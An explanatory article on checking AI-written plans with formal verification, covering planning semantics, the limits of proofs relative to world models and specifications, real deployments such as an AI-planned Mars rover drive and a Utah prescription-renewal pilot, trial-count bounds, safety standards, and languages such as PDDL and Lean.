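# Machine-checkable guarantees for safety-critical plans written by AI

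## What a machine-checked guarantee for a plan says

A machine-checked guarantee for a plan is a mathematical proof, confirmed by a computer program, that the plan reaches its goal and breaks none of a stated set of rules. A plan is a sequence or branching set of actions meant to reach a goal from a given starting state. Such guarantees combine automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence that studies how programs find plans, with formal verification, a branch of computer science that studies how to prove that programs and machines behave as specified. Both of these older fields rely on formal languages, which are notations in which every well-formed expression has one mathematically defined meaning.

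Language models, the neural networks that generate text, now also write plans for customer service, software, robots and drones. They usually write these plans in prose or ordinary program code, without any proof of safety. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, points out that a fluent plan can still break a safety rule or put its steps in the wrong order, for example by opening data before checking who requested it.

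In *AeroEval*, Astu, Rabha and Simmhan (2026) had the language model o3-mini write programs for five kinds of drone mission, and 17 of 50 runs succeeded at the first attempt. That model dates from early 2025, so the rate is a poor guide to current models. Programs with valid syntax can still fly the drone through an obstacle, leave part of a search area uncovered, or never switch from searching to tracking once the target appears. When Astu and colleagues added code checks, a simulated flight and up to three rewrites, 44 of 50 runs succeeded. They state that a passed simulation is empirical evidence, not a formal guarantee. A simulated flight tests only the conditions that someone chose to simulate, while a proof covers every case that the formal description allows.

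### An example with three pylons

Consider an invented drone that inspects the pylons of a power line. It starts at base with a battery charge of 100, and it must inspect pylons P1, P2 and P3 and return. Each inspection uses 5 units of charge. The flights use the following amounts:

| Flight | Charge used |
| --- | --- |
| base–P1 | 20 |
| P1–P2 | 15 |
| P2–P3 | 15 |
| P2–base | 20 |
| P3–base | 25 |

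The operator's safety rule is "keep a reserve of 20". A language model proposes the route P1, P2, P3, base and writes that the reserve is ample.

The drone, the figures and the model's answer are made up, but researchers do give language models similar tasks. The test missions in *AeroGen* (2026) include a delivery round with three stops and a return to the depot within the battery's limits.

### States, actions and valid plans

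A state describes the situation at one moment, using the facts the modeller has chosen to track. For the drone, it is enough to track its location, its charge, and which pylons it has inspected. In the starting state, the drone is at base with 100 units of charge and has inspected no pylons.

An action turns one state into another. It has a precondition, which must hold before the action is allowed, and an effect, which is what it changes. The precondition for flying from base to P1 is that the drone is at base with at least 20 units of charge. The effect is to move the drone to P1 and subtract 20 units. From the starting state, this leads to a state with the drone at P1, a charge of 80 and no pylon inspected. Inspecting P1 requires the drone to be at P1 with at least 5 units, and its effect is to mark P1 as inspected and subtract 5 units. The goal is a condition on the last state, here that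 the drone is back at base and has inspected all three pylons.

The domain model is the formal description of the available actions, with their preconditions and effects. PDDL, the standard planning language, separates this model from the description of each problem, a design choice that *Proof-Carrying Plans* (2020) highlights. An engineer can therefore describe the drone's actions once and reuse the description for each new mission.

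With these terms the definition of a valid plan is short. In the textbook form that *A Preliminary Case Study of Planning With Complex Transitions* (2021) gives, a planning problem is a tuple ⟨F, A, I, G⟩ of state variables F, actions A, an initial state I and a goal G. A plan a₀, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁ is valid if there are states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ such that:

- s₀ is the initial state I;
- for every step i, the precondition of aᵢ holds in sᵢ, and applying the effects of aᵢ to sᵢ gives sᵢ₊₁;
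- the goal G holds in sₙ.

Every variable in this version is either true or false. The drone's charge is a number, so its domain model needs a somewhat richer language.

The definition of a valid plan is longer when actions take time and overlap. Abdulaziz and Koller (2022), in *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning*, split each such action into a start, an end and a condition that must hold throughout. In their example, two passengers use two lifts, and a passenger can enter a lift only if its door stays open the whole time the passenger is entering. Two starts or ends may coincide only if neither changes anything the other requires and neither undoes the other's effects. The definition still requires every condition to hold when the plan needs it and the goal to hold at the end.

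A valid plan can still be unsafe, because the definition of validity covers only preconditions and the goal. The drone's reserve rule is neither, so it belongs in the specification, the formal statement of what a plan must achieve and must never do. Dantas and colleagues write π ⊨ φ for "plan π satisfies property φ", where φ is a formula of temporal logic, a logic with terms for order and time such as "always", "eventually" and "before".

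*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from airline customer service. A plan for cancelling a booking looks up the reservation, cancels it if the customer made it no more than 24 hours ago, and otherwise declines. The plan can run to its end and do what the customer asked, but it omits a step that the airline's policy requires. Before any cancellation, the agent must confirm that the customer has not already flown part of the trip. The formal version of this rule applies to the whole run and requires every cancellation to come after a check on the same reservation that returned "true". Since the plan branches, the rule must hold on every path through it. He and colleagues' software rejects the plan before the agent has touched the booking system.

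A checker is a program that decides whether a given plan satisfies a specification under a domain model. Planning researchers call it a validator. Abdulaziz and Koller explain why it helps to keep the checker separate from the planner. Planners are large programs, tuned for speed, and hard to inspect for mistakes. A checker only tests a finished plan against the definition, so it can be a much simpler program in which people are more likely to notice errors. The check is also the same no matter who or what wrote the plan, which is why a neural network's output can receive a formal guarantee. The check does not use the drone model's remark that the reserve is ample.

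### The guarantee is a conditional

Every machine-checked guarantee for a plan has the same general form:

> If the domain model describes the world, and the specification says what people meant, then carrying out this plan satisfies the specification.

The checker establishes only the "then" part of the guarantee. Its inputs are the text of the domain model with the starting state, the specification, and the plan. Suppose the drone's battery has aged, and the flight from P1 to P2 now uses 22 units instead of the 15 in the model. If nobody has edited the files, the checker returns the same verdict as before. It also returns the same verdict if the operator meant something by "reserve" that the formal rule does not capture. A better checker would not help with either problem, because the information it needs is not in its inputs.

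The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith argued in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) that a "proof of correctness" shows only that two formal descriptions are compatible, and he proposed calling it "relative consistency" instead. In one of his examples, a program must split a number C into two factors, and the specification asks for numbers A and B such that A × B = C. The program always returns 1 and C, so given 14 it returns 1 and 14. The proof that it meets the specification is sound, but the program is useless because the specification omits the requirement that the factors differ from 1.

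Smith's other example concerns the model of the world. On October 5, 1960, the American missile warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet attack. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. The designers had not thought of the moon, so a formal specification would presumably have omitted it too. Smith saw no reason to believe that a proof would have exposed the problem.

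The documentation for seL4, a small operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof of correctness, says that formal proofs prove "exactly what you have stated", which may not be what you mean or want. seL4's developers also publish its trusted base, everything that must be right for the guarantee to hold but that they have not proved. The list in *What the Proofs Assume* includes about 340 lines of assembly code on one type of processor, some 1,200 lines of start-up code, and hardware that works as its makers specify.

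A verified program can still depend on faulty software. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a programmer tested a verified version of the compression library zlib with many generated inputs and found a memory error in the runtime of Lean, the proof software. Every program written in Lean depends on that runtime.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes the same three components for AI systems in general, calling them the world model, the safety specification and the verifier. It requires proof only relative to the world model, so the guarantee depends on that model being right. The paper argues that such a guarantee is still worth having, because every strategy for making AI safe depends on beliefs about the world that could be false, and a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. The developers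 of seL4 make the more practical point that anyone who wants to trust the kernel can examine a short list of assumptions instead of many thousands of lines of code.

This seems right, provided the list of conditions is complete. The seL4 developers concede that in one part of their proof, about how the kernel itself accesses memory, the machine does not check that the list is complete, so readers have to trust that the team thought of every condition.

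The "if" can sometimes be quantified. In a simple case given by Dalrymple and colleagues, the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A plan of n steps that is provably safe in the model then satisfies the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The drone's plan has seven steps, four flights and three inspections. If ε is 1%, a proof about a plan of that length would support about 93% confidence that the plan satisfies its specification in the real world. Justifying the 1% is hard, and the formula doesn't account for a specification that fails to capture what people intended.

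### Four parts of the neuro-symbolic gap

The conditional becomes harder to rely on when neural networks write the formal texts, read the sensors or carry out the plan. The neuro-symbolic gap is the set of unproved steps between what a neural network produces or perceives and the symbols used in a proof. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) describe much of this gap for machines such as self-driving cars and drones. Software turns sensor readings into symbols, derives decisions from them and converts the decisions into physical control, and each conversion can lose information. The gap has four parts.

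Translating requirements means turning what people wrote or said into a formal specification with the same meaning. The formal statement can be precise and still mean something else. For example, "Keep a reserve of 20" could mean that the drone must have 20 units left when it lands, or when it turns for home, in which case it may use them on the trip back. The formal rule must specify which. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026), which deals with the same problem in program verification, calls it the intent-specification gap, and Dantas and colleagues describe the result of verifying against a wrong formalization as false assurance.

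In an experiment at J.P. Morgan, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025, *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*) had GPT-5 turn each prose plan into a formal model and a goal formula, then ran a standard checker on both. Excluding the 7% of cases without a usable result, the verdicts on whether plans were valid were right 95.9% of the time. Some of the formal models passed the check without fully reflecting the plan's intended meaning. When GPT-5 judged the plans itself, without a checker, it was right 99.6% of the time. A formal check therefore does not automatically give more accurate verdicts when a language model writes all of its inputs, but it does add explicit statements that someone else can examine.

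Modelling the world means writing down which actions exist, when they are possible and what they change. The gap is any difference between the written effects and what the actions really do. The drone's model, for example, gives the flight from P1 to P2 a fixed cost of 15, whatever the wind. Testing may not find such errors. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) considers game models that language models write as code. Developers accept such a model once it predicts every move correctly in a sample of random play. A competent player, however, steers towards deep positions that random play seldom reaches. A model can therefore pass with a perfect score and still be wrong in the positions that matter to a competent player.

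Tying symbols to sensor data means deciding, from camera images and instrument readings, which symbolic statements are currently true. If the decision is wrong, the proof starts from a state that the machine is not in. For example, the drone's software might mark P2 as inspected because of a blurred photograph. Textbook planning problems avoid this error by supplying the starting state, but *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) stresses that a robot must first acquire it through perception and interaction.

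Small errors of this kind can ruin a plan. In one robot-arm experiment in *SkillWrapper* (2025), a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, judged six kinds of symbolic statement. Two of them, whether the gripper was empty and whether it was holding something, accounted for all the planning failures. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026) describes a robot looking for a bowl that is inside a cabinet. A planner that treats the vision model's output as certain keeps sending the robot to a bowl it cannot see, and the robot never completes the task.

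Executing the plan as written means the machine carries out the same actions that the checker examined, in the same order and with the same details. The guarantee does not apply when the executor, which may itself be a language model, does something else. He and colleagues state that a fully verified plan guarantees only those executions that follow it, and that their executor may deviate because a language model's output is partly random. They therefore add a runtime monitor, a program that compares each proposed action with the specification and blocks violations before they happen. If the drone flies back to P2 for a sharper photograph, it uses charge that the checked plan does not account for, and the guarantee no longer covers the rest of the flight.

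## Deciding which AI-generated plans need a formal guarantee

A formal guarantee requires someone to write a domain model and a specification before the checker can run, keep both up to date, and make sure that the machine follows the plan that passed. Simulation and expert review take less work, and the teams in the four cases below relied on one or both. Whether these methods are enough depends on how rare a failure has to be and on what they can detect.

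### Four AI planners and how people checked them

NASA's Perseverance rover drove 210 metres across Mars on December 8, 2025, and 246 metres two days later, along routes that Anthropic's language model Claude had planned. NASA JPL, which runs the rover, reports in *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) that Claude used orbital images and slope data to identify bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples. It then laid out a path of waypoints, the fixed locations where the rover takes up new instructions. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, Claude joined ten-metre segments into a path, criticised and revised its drafts, and wrote the commands in the rover's own markup language.

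Engineers ran the commands through a "digital twin", a simulated copy of the rover. They checked more than 500,000 variables to confirm that the commands were compatible with the flight software and to predict the rover's positions and any hazards. Rover drivers also reviewed the route. Ground-level photographs that Claude had not seen gave them a clearer view of sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor, so they divided the route more finely there. NASA JPL says the AI created the route without input from human route planners, but that can only be true of the draft, because the drivers then changed it.

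A simulation predicts wheel slip only as well as its makers know the ground, and the correction at the corridor came from extra photographs. But soft sand can look firm in photographs, and in 2009 an earlier rover, Spirit, drove into a sand trap and never got out. Perseverance's onboard navigation gives it some protection by steering around obstacles between waypoints. NASA JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* describes how the drivers later replay a drive to see why the rover preferred one path to the others.

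Since January 2026, Doctronic's AI system has offered $4 prescription renewals for about 190 medicines in Utah, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). The plan for each patient is short. The system verifies the medicine, asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and whether the treatment still works, then renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. Under the pilot's design, physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before anything reaches a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 afterwards. After that, the system works on its own and clinicians review random samples.

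Reported rates of physician agreement with the system vary by source and period. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports that Doctronic's own data at launch showed agreement in more than 99% of cases. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months of the pilot the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the company's physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. From January through September, patients made 2,317 requests, of which the AI completed fewer than 600. Reviewers flagged 13 renewals for safety concerns, and in each case both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides that state officials showed the medical licensing board, gives a more favourable account. It reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often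 as with each other and that the system generally erred towards caution. The officials also listed one drug that they had removed from the programme.

The review could miss anything absent from the patient's answers. Safe use of some medicines on the list, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, requires blood tests. Nonalgorithmic cites researchers who wrote in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that public materials do not show that the system can see laboratory results or physicians' notes. They wrote, "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." A physician who reviewed only the chatbot's record of the conversation would lack the same information. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), state officials examined whether to make the pilot conditional on access to the patient's existing health record, and their slides list improved record requirements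 among the changes to the pilot.

The third case is a research prototype. *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty* (Ho, Adang and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner for a simulated rover modelled on NASA's VIPER Moon mission. The rover has 24 hours to drill at three sites, survey at least 190 metres of ground and reach an exit point. Drilling takes 5.5 hours per site, which leaves about 7.5 hours for everything else. The rover's speed is uncertain and depends on its heading, because a low sun interferes with the cameras. A search algorithm picks the route by simulating many possible continuations, and a language model explains the result to scientists.

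Ho and colleagues think that checking a handcrafted route against all these constraints by hand is likely impractical. Their tool instead simulates the chosen plan many times with random speeds, then reports how long the runs took and what share succeeded. This check would miss delays that the assumed speeds do not cover. The language model's explanations are a second weak point, since 90.9% of its answers were faithful to the planner's output. A scientist who reviewed plans only through these explanations would be misled by about one answer in eleven.

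Radiotherapy planning divides the work differently. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) connected a language-model agent to a clinical treatment planning system, the software that computes how much radiation each tissue will receive. The agent proposes dose constraints, the software searches for beam settings that meet them, and the agent adjusts the constraints in response. An established program therefore calculates the dose for every plan the language model influences. That calculation takes the outlines of the tumour and organs as given, so it cannot detect a misplaced outline or weight the patient has lost since the scan.

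### What each kind of check can establish

| Check | What it can establish | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expert review | A competent person found no fault in this plan | Faults that are hard to see, or that depend on facts the reviewer lacks |
| Real-world trials | An upper bound on the failure rate in conditions like those of the trials | Rare failures and new conditions |
| Simulation | The plan works in the simulated cases that someone chose or sampled | Cases outside the sample, and errors in the simulator |
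| Formal check | The plan satisfies the specification in every case the domain model allows | Errors in the domain model or the specification |

Expert review is the only check in the table that can bring in information nobody had thought to include, as the Mars drivers did with their photographs. A formal checker would have accepted the original route if the route satisfied the specification on the orbital map.

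*Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, by Ul Ain, Kole and colleagues, replaces sampled simulations of drone missions with an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetical constraints has a solution. The solver searches for a permitted arrangement of obstacles and no-fly zones in which a flight could break the mission's requirements. If one exists, the engineer gets the arrangement and the flight path as a counterexample. If none exists, the mission is safe in every arrangement within the stated bounds. These bounds limit the airspace and the number of obstacles and no-fly zones, and the result doesn't cover arrangements that exceed them.

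### How many trials would be enough

Unlike a proof, a real-world test requires no model of the world, but showing that a plan's failure rate is low takes many trials.

Suppose a planner writes an unsafe plan with unknown probability p, and n independent trials all pass. The probability of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

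(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If the failure probability p were higher than about 3/n, the chance of n trials without a failure would be less than 5%. A bound of one in a million therefore takes about three million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the tester needs about 4.7 million trials in total to reach one in a million.

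For the Utah pilot, 250 clean reviews in a group of medicines would support a bound of 1.2% on the rate of unsafe renewals. If the next 1,000 were clean too, the bound would fall to 0.24%, which still allows up to 2,400 unsafe renewals in a million. One unsafe renewal among the first 250 would put the bound at about 1.9%. The two Mars drives are too few for the approximation, but the exact formula gives a bound of 78%. The drives show that the method can work, but they provide almost no evidence about how often it fails.

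Real trials on the necessary scale are usually impractical. Three million drone flights of 20 minutes each add up to a million hours, or 114 years of continuous flying for one drone. Simulated flights are much faster to run. If each takes a minute of computing, 1,000 computers can finish three million in just over two days. The bound then applies only to failures in the simulator, so someone still has to show that the simulator resembles the real world.

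The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and that future use will resemble them. Strictly speaking, a new version of the language model breaks the second assumption and restarts the count. So does a user who tries to trick the system, because a clean record with ordinary patients is no evidence about adversarial use. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an early status report on the pilot, states that nobody had reported a serious safety incident but that outside testers had identified potential vulnerabilities under adversarial use.

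Formal checking avoids part of this problem because it examines each plan separately. *SafePilot* (Xu, Liu and Kong, 2026) points out that proving a language model will always write safe plans is practically infeasible because the models have so many parameters. Their software checks each finished plan instead. If a plan breaks a rule, the software sends the language model an explanation of the violation and requests a new plan, until one passes or it reaches a limit on attempts. If the model writes an unsafe plan one time in twenty, a sound checker with a correct specification and domain model will reject all of those plans, though this causes delay.

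The domain model still needs trials, however. The invented drone's model assumes that the flight from P1 to P2 uses 15 units of charge. If 300 test flights all stay within that figure, the 3/n rule supports only a 1% bound on the chance that the next flight exceeds it. A safety margin helps more than further flights would. If the model assumes 25 units for a flight that normally uses 15, an engineer can argue that 25 is enough from the physics of the battery and the wind as well as from the number of successful flights.

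### When a formal check is worth its cost

The clearest reason to require a proof is that a plan could cause irreversible harm, such as giving a hospital patient the wrong dose of radiation. When failures are minor and reversible, as a wrongly cancelled airline booking usually is, a team can let them happen, count them and fix the planner. The 3/n rule is then not much of an obstacle.

The decision also depends on how long people have to step in. A signal takes about twenty minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so a rover's operators see the result of a drive only after it has happened. If a drone runs low on charge over a river, its operator has only seconds to respond. But a patient or pharmacist may notice a wrong prescription refill before the patient takes the first tablet, and can ask for a physician.

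The number of plans also matters. Reviewers can carefully read two Mars routes in a week. But a fleet of 500 drones, each replanning every ten minutes, would produce 24,000 plans in an eight-hour shift. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each plan can review 96 in a shift, so the operator would need 250 reviewers, and the drones would have to wait for them. A checker that takes a second per plan could check all 24,000 in under seven hours on one computer.

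These considerations decide whether a guarantee is worth having, but whether a team can get one depends first on whether the rules are already written down. No-fly zones and dose limits are written down, and so are some of the limits on the Utah system. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) lists these as no controlled substances, no new prescriptions and no changes to treatment. A program can check each of them against a list or a record. Whether a treatment still works is a clinical judgement, and a formal definition of "works" would mostly hide that judgement.

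The facts that the rules mention must also be measurable when the plan runs. The drone can read its battery charge, but the Mars rover has no comparable way to measure how firm the sand ahead of it is. The Utah case is in between because a laboratory can measure thyroid hormone, but a checker can use the result only if it has access to it.

The invented drone does well on every criterion, but few real tasks do. A team can still check part of a task formally and leave the rest to human judgment. In Utah, a formal check could guarantee that no renewal breaks the written limits, while a clinician judges whether the medicine remains appropriate. Specialised languages for clinical guidelines could express some of the rules in between, such as one that requires a recent blood test. Such a partial guarantee is worth having if nobody advertises it as a proof that the renewal is safe.

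Formal checking suits some tasks badly even when the stakes are high. A flood evacuation depends on roads whose condition changes by the hour and on whether people follow instructions, so the domain model may be out of date before the checker finishes. For a lunar rover, the problem is uncertain driving speed. A rule that the rover always finishes within 24 hours may be false for every useful route, because a long enough delay can make the rover late on any of them. Ho and colleagues' planner therefore uses the 90th percentile of the driving time. A probabilistic checker could compute the chance of finishing on time, but its answer would depend on the assumed distribution of speeds, as the simulation's does.

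### The case for simulation and expert review

For many plans a good simulator and a careful expert are enough, and the Mars drives are the best example. The plans were short. The engineers use the simulator every day, so they have had many chances to notice its errors. The drivers had better pictures than the planner and time to study them. A formal proof would have needed a mathematical model of Martian sand, and the engineers who wrote it would have had to guess at the same unknowns. The work would also have used up some of the time saved by Claude, which the engineers expect to halve route-planning time.

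Formal methods for language-model agents are also less mature than the word "guarantee" suggests. Dantas and colleagues found no system that gives formally grounded safety guarantees for an agent's whole task. They gave the lowest certainty rating to seven of the nine main claims in the field, mostly because each is supported by only one or two studies in narrow domains. A team that chooses formal checking therefore takes on research problems as well as engineering ones.

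The standard of comparison also matters. In their memorandum on health records, Utah's officials weighed the benefits of access against the information that US clinicians routinely have when they renew prescriptions. If a busy physician often renews without looking at recent test results, it seems unfair to demand perfection from the machine. This comparison is reasonable for an average renewal, but weaker for errors that the machine would repeat in every similar patient, because different physicians would have made different mistakes.

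The argument for expert review holds only while experts read the plans, and the people who run these projects hope to reduce how much reading experts do. Vandi Verma, a roboticist at JPL, looks forward to kilometre-scale drives that require as little work as possible from operators. Utah's third phase replaces full review with random samples. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) names three further pilots in the state, by Legion, Nolla and August AI, and State of Utah slides mention about 40 new proposals. Expert review is good evidence for the plans that experts reviewed. Once experts stop reviewing, their earlier agreement is a set of past trials, and the 3/n rule determines how strong that evidence is.

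### What safety standards and regulators accept

Safety standards have accepted formal proof as evidence for years, though for software, not individual plans. In aviation, DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the software standard DO-178C, lets developers replace some reviews and tests with formal analysis. The method must be sound, and the developers must justify every assumption behind it. They must still run tests on the real hardware, because a proof about a program does not cover the processor that runs it.

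Railway and industrial standards set requirements by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 for the least critical functions to 4 for the most critical. The railway software standard EN 50128, which EN 50716 replaced in 2023, recommends formal methods at SIL 1 and 2 and highly recommends them at SIL 3 and 4. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, recommends them for software requirements at SIL 2 and 3 and highly recommends them at SIL 4. A developer may omit a highly recommended method but has to explain why.

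Testing cannot be the only evidence for a function at the highest level, SIL 4. If it runs continuously, it must average less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this through testing would take 300 million hours of operation without such a failure, or about 34,000 years.

None of these standards was written for a language model that produces a new plan every few minutes. IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. A plan checker fits the standards much better, since it is an ordinary program with a fixed task that engineers can specify and test. The engineers would still have to justify the domain model and everything that happens after the check.

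Rules for AI itself require other kinds of evidence. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk systems to have risk management, human oversight and an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, but not formal proof. In the United States, state and federal laws allow only licensed professionals to prescribe. Utah waived those requirements for Doctronic, and the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that a five-member board of AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversees the programme.

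Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. Officials refused in April 2026, saying that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. They wrote that the system must show "consistent safety" before it moves to the next phase, but did not specify in their letter what failure rate would meet this condition. For the longer term, the state is considering supervision by physicians, a licence that an AI system could earn much as a doctor does, clinical trials, and monitoring throughout a model's life.

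## Choosing a language in which the plan can be checked

To get a formal guarantee, a team has to write the plan and its rules in a language that a checker can process, and the choice of language limits what the checker can establish. Basic PDDL, for example, has no numbers, so a plan written in it could pass the check and still drain a drone's battery. More expressive languages can state more rules, but checks in them often take longer, and some questions become undecidable, meaning no program can answer them correctly in every case.

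Few languages suit the domain model, the plan and the specification alike. PDDL and timed automata mainly describe actions, behaviour trees and ordinary program code describe plans, and temporal logic describes requirements. Projects therefore often combine two languages, and any translation between them must also be correct.

The table compares the main candidates. "Polynomial time" means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as its square. Algorithms that run in polynomial time are usually fast in practice.

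| Language | Does each plan have one meaning? | Checking a given plan | Small or verified checker? | Time, quantities, branching, uncertainty | Can a domain expert read it? | Can a language model write it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prose | No | No program can prove it safe | No | All, loosely | Yes | Yes |
| Flowcharts and workflow files without semantics | No | Only by running them | No | Branching; the rest as free text | Yes | Yes |
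| General program code | Usually | Undecidable in general | Only for restricted code | All | If they program | Yes |
| Basic PDDL | Yes, apart from "either" supertypes | Polynomial time | Yes, verified | None of these | With training | Often, with feedback from tools |
| PDDL 2.1 | Yes, once a rule on timing is settled | Polynomial time for simple arithmetic | Verified for time, not for numbers | Time and quantities | With training | Often, but with less evidence |
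| Timed automata | Yes | Decidable, but can be slow if all timings count | Yes, verified | Time, branching, uncertain durations, bounded whole numbers | Small diagrams | Less evidence |
| Temporal logic over finite traces | Yes | Polynomial time for one run | Yes, small | Order of events | Short formulas | Short formulas |
| Temporal logic over signals | Yes | Polynomial time for one recorded run | Yes, small | Time and quantities | Short formulas | Short formulas |
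| Behaviour trees | Only for a given software library | Depends on the actions in the tree | Seldom | Branching | Yes, as diagrams | Yes |
| Programs with proofs in Dafny or Lean | Yes | Checking a finished Lean proof is decidable; finding one is not | Lean has a small core; Dafny relies on a large solver | All, if someone models them | Seldom | Yes, often including the proof |

### Prose, flowcharts and program code

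The instruction "Inspect P1, then P2, unless the battery is low" is ambiguous because the condition may apply to both inspections or only to P2. A program cannot prove anything about the plan until someone decides which is meant. Flowcharts can be ambiguous too, because their boxes contain prose. In *Improving medical protocols by formal methods*, ten Teije, Marcos and colleagues (2006) studied an American protocol for jaundice in newborns. Its flowchart used the terms "jaundiced", "clinically jaundiced" and "clinically significant jaundice by medical judgement" without defining them, so the researchers had trouble telling whether they meant the same thing.

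Workflow files, which list steps with settings such as "retry: 3" or "on failure: continue", have a related problem. Their syntax is exact, but their meaning depends on the program that runs them. If a new release of that program counts the original attempt as one of the three, the same file describes a different plan, with at most three attempts instead of four.

Ordinary program code usually has an exact meaning, and language models write it well, but it can express too much for a checker to handle every program. Alan Turing and Henry Rice proved that no program can decide, for every other program, whether that program ever stops or ever does some particular thing. A simple example is a drone program that keeps flying ten metres further until it sees the target, because whether it stops depends on where the target is.

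Restricting the code makes useful checks possible again. *Biocoder* describes a programming language for biology laboratory protocols. A tool simulates a protocol and tracks the volume in each container, so it detects any attempt to overfill a container or remove more liquid than it holds. The check works for given values of the program's parameters and has trouble with steps that leave an unknown volume, such as centrifugation. BioCoder also turns its programs back into readable text. Experts compared this text with the original for seven protocols and judged it complete and faithful each time. An expert who cannot read the language can therefore still review a protocol written in it, provided that the program producing the text is correct.

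### The drone in PDDL and in Lean

PDDL 2.1, published in 2003, added numbers and durations to the basic language. With numbers, the drone's flight looks like this:

```
(:action fly
  :parameters (?from ?to - place)
  :precondition (and (at ?from)
                     (route ?from ?to)
                     (>= (charge) (cost ?from ?to)))
  :effect (and (not (at ?from))
               (at ?to)
               (decrease (charge) (cost ?from ?to))))
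```

The names with question marks are variables. Replacing them with base and P1 gives the flight from base to P1, with the same precondition and effect as before. The added condition "route" limits the drone to flights in the table.

If "keep a reserve of 20" means that the drone lands with at least 20 units, the rule fits into the goal:

```
(:goal (and (at base)
            (inspected p1) (inspected p2) (inspected p3)
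            (>= (charge) 20)))
```

In Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant, the same action is a function from states to states. Leaving out the declarations of places, routes and costs, it reads:

```
def fly (a b : Place) (s : State) : Option State :=
  if s.place = a ∧ route a b ∧ cost a b ≤ s.charge then
    some { s with place := b, charge := s.charge - cost a b }
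  else none

def keepsReserve (s : State) : Prop :=
  s.place = Place.base → s.charge ≥ 20
```

The result "none" means the drone is not allowed to make the flight. keepsReserve requires at least 20 units whenever the drone is at base, and a proof would have to show that this holds in every state of the plan.

The language model's proposed route fails under both versions because the drone leaves P3 with 35 units and lands with 10. It passes if the operator meant that the drone must have 20 units when it turns for home. A PDDL goal cannot express that requirement because it covers only the last state. The modeller would have to add a separate action for flying home, with the 20 units as a precondition, or use PDDL 3.0, a later version with operators such as "always".

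Numeric conditions also limit the choice of checker. Abdulaziz and Lammich, in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, and Abdulaziz and Koller built plan checkers with machine-checked proofs of correctness, but neither checker supports numeric conditions. In the drone's case, the modeller could replace the numeric charge with 21 true-or-false facts. The drone uses charge in multiples of five units, so the charge has only 21 possible values. The file would be longer and harder to read, and a flight that used 22 units would have to count as 25. Rounding up is safe, but it may rule out some flights that the battery could manage.

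Language models can often write PDDL, especially with tools that detect their mistakes. *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) gave open-weight models a prose description of each task that named the actions but left out their preconditions and effects. The models wrote PDDL files, used a syntax checker and a planner to find errors, and revised the files. The resulting plans worked for 89.6% of 106 test problems, compared with at most 74.5% when models wrote the plans directly.

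Some of the remaining errors are hard to see. *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (2026) gives the example of a model that created both "tile-clear" and "tile-free" for the same fact, so an action that makes a tile clear doesn't enable an action that needs it to be free. Running a planner exposes this mistake if it finds no plan, but it can't expose a missing rule that makes the task easier. In one of Laule and colleagues' tasks, for example, a robot sorts rings on pegs, and models often produced plans that moved a ring from underneath another one.

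*SPAR* (2025), a study of PDDL for drones, compares a generated domain model with a reference model in both directions. The generated model allows too much if its plans fail in the reference model, and forbids too much if the reference model's plans fail in it. This test needs a correct reference model, which a team with a new task will not have.

### How hard it is to check a plan and to find one

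A program checks a plan in basic PDDL by going through the plan's actions once, in order. Lin, Olz and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Computational Complexity of Plan Verification* that this takes polynomial time. It still takes polynomial time when the domain model contains general actions such as "fly from ?from to ?to", because the checker only has to match the names in the plan to the variables.

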